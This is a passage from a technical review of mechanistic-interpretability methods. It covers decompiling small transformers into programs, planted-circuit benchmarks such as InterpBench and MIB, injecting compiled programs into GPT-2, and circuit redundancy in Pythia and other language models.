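The current token is 14, and only position 2 has 14 as its previous token, so the program copies the 23 from there. An induction head uses the same mechanism. After the 9 there is nothing left to copy, so a constant bias toward the end token decides the output. A special rule handles the first token after the divider. Repeated tokens cause trouble. If the string were 14, 23, 14, 6, two positions would match, and the copying rule would not determine whether to write 23 or 6.

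Anyone who writes RASP would recognise this program, and theorists had already proposed it for the task. The trained network's sorting algorithm is less like Tracr's, which computes every number's target position by counting. The trained network writes its answer one number at a time, each time finding the smallest number larger than the one it just wrote. For example, when it sorts the list 10, 15, 4, 9 and has just written 9, its attention favours 10 over 15, and an MLP then selects 10. When no larger number exists, attention spreads out and the MLP selects the end token.

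So the trained network has no variable like `target_pos`. It also relies on graded attention, in which 10 gets more weight than 15, whereas a RASP selector gives equal weight to everything it selects. Success on Tracr's sorting model therefore doesn't show that a grouping method could handle the algorithm this network learned.

### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. At least one network generalised on eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and the method extracted a program for each of these eight. It failed on the other three tasks, which were addition, parity and copying with repeats.

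The formal languages gave a weaker result. Networks generalised on 14 of 17 languages, and the method succeeded on nine of those 14 and on none of the other three. One of the nine is trivial because the language contains only strings of 1s, and the extracted program ignores its input. The five failures among the 14 all involved networks that needed normal layer normalisation. These networks may still run simple algorithms that the method can't express.

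Another failure raises a question about the conjecture itself. It involves the language of strings over 0, 1 and 2 in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. C-RASP cannot express this rule, and transformers failed to generalise on it in the 2024 experiments. This time the network got every test string right, but Huang, Bakalova and colleagues suggest that their test strings may have been too easy. If so, a high score on longer inputs isn't always evidence of a general algorithm.

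The most striking reduction was for the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, where a four-layer network's program shrank from 16,201,616 lines to three. Those three lines average the tokens so far and output the one with the largest share. The starting count was so high mostly because D-RASP writes out every possible route through the network. A one-layer network's program for the same task started with 56 lines and ended as the same three. That match is better evidence that both networks learned the same method than the size of the reduction is.

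### Do the programs describe the networks?

The algorithms these networks learned aren't known in advance, and the 90% test compares only predictions, which can be the same for programs with different variables. The evidence here is stronger than matching outputs alone, because the variables come from rewriting the network's own weights. But pruning and replacement can still change how the program works in ways the test doesn't catch. Interchange interventions on variables such as `previous` would be a more direct test. Running the whole method on models with a planted algorithm would also help.

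A program could also meet the threshold while omitting a rule that the network follows on 8% of inputs, and it would be chosen over a longer program that included the rule. The average match was about 95%, above the minimum, but random test inputs can miss rare failures. One of Lee and colleagues' programs, which counts how often each symbol occurs, made no mistakes on its test sample but failed on a string of seven 4s. It counted all seven correctly but answered six, because no training example had needed the answer seven. They could find such errors by checking every possible input, which is feasible only for very short strings.

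Failures to decompile networks that don't generalise are also hard to interpret. A program had to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so for these networks it had to reproduce their mistakes on long inputs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but poor beyond it, and required a match only up to 50. Three could then be decompiled, but for the other three, making layer normalisation linear still ruined the match. Some networks that fail on long inputs may therefore have a simple method for short ones, and failure to decompile a network doesn't show that it lacks one.

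To see how much depends on chance, the researchers trained ten networks per algorithmic task with the same settings but different random seeds:

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs of tokens | 10 | 7 | 4 |
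| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The method produced nearly the same program every time for the simplest tasks, but several programs, often similar, for the copying tasks. The differences could mean that the networks learned different algorithms, or that the method described one algorithm in different ways, since a network can have more than one valid description. The table also shows that generalising and being decompilable don't always go together.

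All these networks were small, with at most four layers and four heads per layer, and each learned a single task. For the main results, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues tried 108 combinations of settings per task and kept the network that generalised best. Selecting the best network is a sensible way to find out whether training can ever produce such programs, but it gives little evidence of how often it does. Counting has a short program, yet nine out of ten networks failed to generalise on it with the settings used in the seed experiment.

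## Does success on these test models carry over to language models?

Researchers infer from these tests that a method that fails on a small model with a known algorithm will also fail on a large one. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find accurate circuits in InterpBench's small models won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models. Researchers also infer that they can trust a method on unknown models once it has succeeded on known ones. Gupta and colleagues don't draw this second conclusion, and they warn that results on such small models may not represent larger ones.

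Failure on a test model implies failure on language models only if the test model is easier in every way that matters to the method. An SIIT model is easier in most ways, since it has few components and a sharp boundary around its circuit. But a method can still fail on it because of a quirk that language models don't share. The tiny gradients that may have hurt EAP on InterpBench are a possible example, since nobody trains a language model to perfect accuracy under intervention. Success may not carry over either, because it may depend on the test model having a single task, few features or no backup components.

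### Ranking the same methods in both settings

*MIB* allows a direct comparison, because it scores circuit-finding methods on one model with a planted IOI circuit and on four language models, including GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B. For the planted circuit, the score is edge AUROC. Nobody knows the true connections in the language models, so the score there depends on behaviour. Let m(C) be how strongly a circuit C favours the correct answer over the answer to the source input. The share of the full model's preference that the circuit recovers is

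f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component's output replaced. The distance score, which Tan and colleagues also used, is the area between f and 1 across ten circuit sizes, so 0 is best. A circuit that favours the right answer too strongly scores as badly as one that favours it too weakly.

| Method | Planted circuit, edge AUROC | GPT-2, IOI, distance | Qwen, IOI, distance | Qwen, multiple choice, distance |
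|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| EAP, learned constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| EAP, source values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Node EAP-IG | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
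| Node EAP | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Exact patching replaces each connection separately and measures the effect, while EAP and EAP-IG estimate it. The versions of EAP use different replacement values. One version of EAP-IG averages the slope along a path between the two inputs, and the other averages it separately at each layer. The learned mask resembles edge subnetwork probing. The information flow routes method compares vectors without intervening.

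Exact patching is a counterexample to the pessimistic conclusion. It does worse than guessing on the planted circuit but better than every other method on GPT-2. Across the ten methods, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about zero, and it rises to only about 0.3 without exact patching. *MIB* suggests that exact patching did poorly because it was too slow to run on many examples and because it tests each connection separately. Neither reason explains a score below chance, which requires a systematic error, such as ranking connections with strong negative effects at the bottom.

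Part of the mismatch comes from how the methods are scored. Tan and colleagues had already found, on a single set of planted models, that a method can preserve behaviour well but rank the connections poorly. The behavioural test also replaces everything outside the circuit with values from the source input, which favours methods that use the same replacement in their search. This probably explains why EAP drops so far on GPT-2 when it uses averages or constants instead.

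The methods' scores also differ between language models. On IOI, exact patching scores 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen. The rank correlation between the GPT-2 and Qwen scores is about 0.47, while the correlation between the planted circuit and Qwen scores is about 0.65. With ten methods and one planted model, this difference could easily be chance, but the planted model doesn't seem to predict the Qwen scores any worse than GPT-2 does.

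A later competition based on the benchmark produced the same kind of disagreement. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a method that scores whole paths through the network got 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen, again on IOI. Averaging the scores of several methods did well more consistently, as did dropping connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. None of the new entries has a score on the planted circuit, so we can't tell whether these improvements made the circuits more accurate or only better at reproducing the model's behaviour.

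Success on test models does not always carry over to language models. ACDC and EAP-IG nearly tied on InterpBench, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap between them on a copying task in Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With circuits of equal size, ACDC recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy and EAP-IG only 2% to 15%. EAP-IG keeps the connections with the highest individual scores, and these may not form an unbroken path from input to output.

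This seems to conflict with EAP-IG's good results on the language models above, but the distance score gives little weight to small circuits. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 2% of the connections and everything from 5% upward would still score about 0.035. The best ACDC circuits in the largest Pythia model contain about 3% of its connections. The scoring can't explain the whole conflict, since EAP-IG sometimes needed five times as many connections as ACDC to recover even half the accuracy. The copying test is also stricter, because the right token has to rank above every other token in the vocabulary, not just one alternative.

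### Locating variables without an answer key

*MIB* also tests methods for locating variables, but only in language models. A researcher proposes the high-level model, and the score is IIA. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed variables are the position of the correct option and its letter. Suppose the base prompt has options A to D and the fourth is correct, while the source prompt labels its options E, Z, F and L and the third is correct. Putting the source's position into the base should make the model answer C, the third letter in the base, while putting in the source's letter should make it answer F.

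The table shows the IIA in Llama-3.1 8B as a percentage, averaged over layers. A learned mask selected the dimensions and the autoencoder features.

| Method | Answer position | Answer letter | Country of a city | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 | 94 | 58 | 54 |
| Selected dimensions | 66 | 86 | 53 | 47 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58 | 80 | 50 | 38 |
| Whole vector | 46 | 77 | 47 | 35 |

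DAS has an advantage because it uses the high-level model to learn its directions. More surprisingly, sparse autoencoder features do worse than the raw dimensions of the residual stream. We can't say whether a test on models whose algorithm is known would have predicted this, because nobody seems to have run one.

The carry result is hard to interpret because Llama's algorithm is unknown. When the source inputs differed from the base only in the carry, DAS appeared to find the carry variable in Llama's middle layers. But in those pairs, a different carry always meant a different tens digit in the answer, so DAS had probably found that digit instead. With random sources, the result disappeared. According to the benchmark paper, Llama may have no carry variable, or may store it non-linearly. In a compiled adder, we would know that the variable exists and how it is stored, so a failure to find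 it would be due to the method.

In the 2025 competition, one team added non-linear steps to DAS. This raised the average IIA for a city's country from 58% to 70% in Llama, but a version the team tried on the carry scored 53%, no better than DAS. Arad and colleagues caution that such flexible methods can find variables that aren't in the model, and call for more controls. Sutter, Yao and colleagues later found a false carry variable in the same model, which justifies the concern.

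### Putting a known program into GPT-2

Another way to narrow the gap between test models and language models is to put a known program into an existing language model. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto compiled three RASP programs and trained GPT-2-large to hold the programs' variables in its residual stream. One program checks whether each type of bracket balances, ignoring how different types overlap. Another counts the x's in a string, and the third adds two numbers.

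The training loss has three parts:

L = L_task + L_program + L_text

L_task rewards correct answers, and L_text penalises changes to the model's predictions on ordinary text. L_program makes the residual stream match the compiled one. If hᵢ is GPT-2's residual stream after layer i, cᵢ is the compiled model's and W is a learned linear map, then L_program is the average over layers of

1 − cos(W hᵢ, cᵢ)

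This is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. After the last matched layer, training also replaces the part of the stream that W doesn't use with the same part from another example, so GPT-2 can't rely on information stored outside the program's variables at that point.

W then serves as a decoder. For the string `[(])`, it gives the number of open square brackets as 1, 1, 0, 0 and the number of open round brackets as 0, 1, 1, 0, matching the program's values. Unlike SIIT, this method produces a value map. But it doesn't assign variables to particular heads or MLPs, so it doesn't provide a correct grouping of components to check against.

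Vergara-Browne and Soto tested whether the model uses these variables by adding noise to the residual stream after the last matched layer. In the bracket task, noise in the directions that encode the answer did more damage than equally strong noise in random directions. This is modest evidence, because training had already forced the model to rely on the decoded part of the stream there. The result also doesn't show that GPT-2 computes each variable from the earlier ones as the program does. Interchange interventions on the intermediate counts would test that.

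The next table compares the injected models with models trained the same way but without L_program or the replacement step. The last column shows whether the compiled program itself could solve the task.

| Test | Injected | Fine-tuned | Compiled program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, as in training | 99.9% | 100.0% | yes |
| Brackets, last one missing | 96.6% | 75.3% | yes |
| Brackets, three times the length | 98.5% | 88.6% | no |
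| Brackets, a new type added | 99.1% | 84.3% | no |
| Counting, as in training | 99.2% | 99.8% | yes |
| Counting, only x's | 21.9% | 33.3% | yes |
| Counting, y replaced with z | 4.6% | 3.0% | yes |
| Counting, three times the length | 2.8% | 3.5% | no |
| Addition, as in training | 95.0% | 99.7% | yes |
| Addition, carrying through every digit | 47.8% | 49.1% | yes |
| Addition, four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% | no |

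Injection did little harm to the model's other abilities. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, stayed within 0.5% of its original value on a separate text.

The counting results show that the answer key holds only near the training data. The compiled program checks for x's, so replacing every y with z doesn't affect it. If GPT-2 were running that program, its accuracy would stay near 99% after the replacement, but its accuracy falls to 4.6%. The loss compared the two residual streams only on strings of x's and y's, and many different computations could produce a match on those strings. On other inputs, W still produces a value for every variable, but that value may be meaningless.

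The bracket results are better, but they don't prove that the models still follow the program on inputs unlike the training data. Every string with its last bracket missing is unbalanced, so a model biased toward answering "no" would also do well on these strings. The compiled model can't process inputs three times the training length, so a model that scores 98.5% on them can't be following it exactly. A researcher could use these models to test an interpretability method, but should use only inputs like those in training.

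### Many circuits for one computation

An injected or compiled program normally computes each variable once, but ordinary language models often have several routes to the same result. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this by extracting 75 circuits with ACDC, using three runs for each combination of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) and five sets of words. Four of the sets each contained words of a particular frequency in the training data, and the fifth mixed them. Each prompt had five words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and the model had to predict the target.

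Most of the variation between the circuits for rare and common words came from the extraction. In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequencies shared on average 36.6% of their combined connections, but circuits from repeated runs on words of the same frequency shared only 38.5%. The low overlap between frequencies is therefore little evidence of a separate mechanism for each.

Connections that ACDC had selected for only one set of words also helped with the others. Adding these connections to the ones selected for all five sets raised accuracy on the other sets by 81% to 97% of the gain on the original set. In all models except the smallest, the connections selected for at least three of the five sets recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement had similar results.

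The team also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different sets, and IIA was at least 94% in the four larger models. I would give this less weight because the stream at that position contains the answer late in the network, so swapping all of it will change the output regardless of how the model computed that answer.

The most useful control came from small transformers trained to follow two rules. Direct knockouts first showed that six of these networks used different components for each rule, and the circuit tests also detected the difference. This is a good use of known models because it checks whether a test can detect separate mechanisms without assuming that Pythia resembles the small networks.

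Redundancy would explain these results, because a small change in the data may determine which of two backup routes ACDC keeps. The connections common to all five sets recovered 71% of the circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. This suggests that larger models have more alternative routes, although five models aren't enough to separate the effect of size from other differences.

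A single circuit may contain only part of a variable. Suppose heads A and B both write the same value, and a later component reads their sum. The correct group is {A, B}, but one run of ACDC returns A and another returns B. Swapping only A leaves half of the sum unchanged, so a researcher might reject the group {A} even though its label is right. Someone who compared the two runs might conclude that A and B belong to different algorithms.

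Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that most runs select. This is a sensible way to find a stable core, but it can discard alternatives that belong in a group. If component A appears in two of three runs and component B in one, the majority vote removes B. To find the whole group, a researcher should also collect the components that appear only occasionally and swap them together.

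This problem doesn't appear in compiled models because Tracr computes each variable in one place, and SIIT's strictness loss trains away any backups outside the assigned components. A grouping method can therefore score perfectly on these models even if it can't detect when two separate components do the same job.

Redundancy can also make an incomplete circuit look complete. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component if the circuit includes at least one of them. Keeping these extra connections raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five sets from about 12% to about 97% in the largest Pythia model, and by 22 points in the smallest. When the true circuit is known, such extra connections count as errors, as they did for node subnetwork probing on InterpBench.

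### What a model with one task leaves out

Each InterpBench model performs only one task, so it can't show whether a method distinguishes components specific to that task from those the network needs for every task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions. For each prompt, they used EAP-IG to select the top 10% of heads and MLP blocks. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of its prompts.

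Setting a task's own circuit to zero reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing other tasks' circuits did. With a different attribution method, the difference was 5.4 points. On a scale where 1 means identical, circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for the circuits that the two methods found for the same task.

Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks, with a difference of 29.4 points under EAP-IG. But they varied from prompt to prompt. The neurons shared across a task's prompts typically made up only 4% of a single prompt's circuit, compared with 89% for components. Sparse autoencoder features in one of the models behaved much like neurons.

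Zeroing is a coarse test because it removes everything an MLP block does. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions using averages instead of zeros. Interchange interventions might separate the tasks better, since they change only what differs between two prompts.

In Llama-3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, and one was an attention head that mostly attended to the start of the text. Components like these are hard to place in a grouping map because they may not carry any variable in the algorithm for addition, yet they can't go in the dummy class if the model needs them to add. InterpBench doesn't test how a grouping method would handle them, because each of its models performs only one task.
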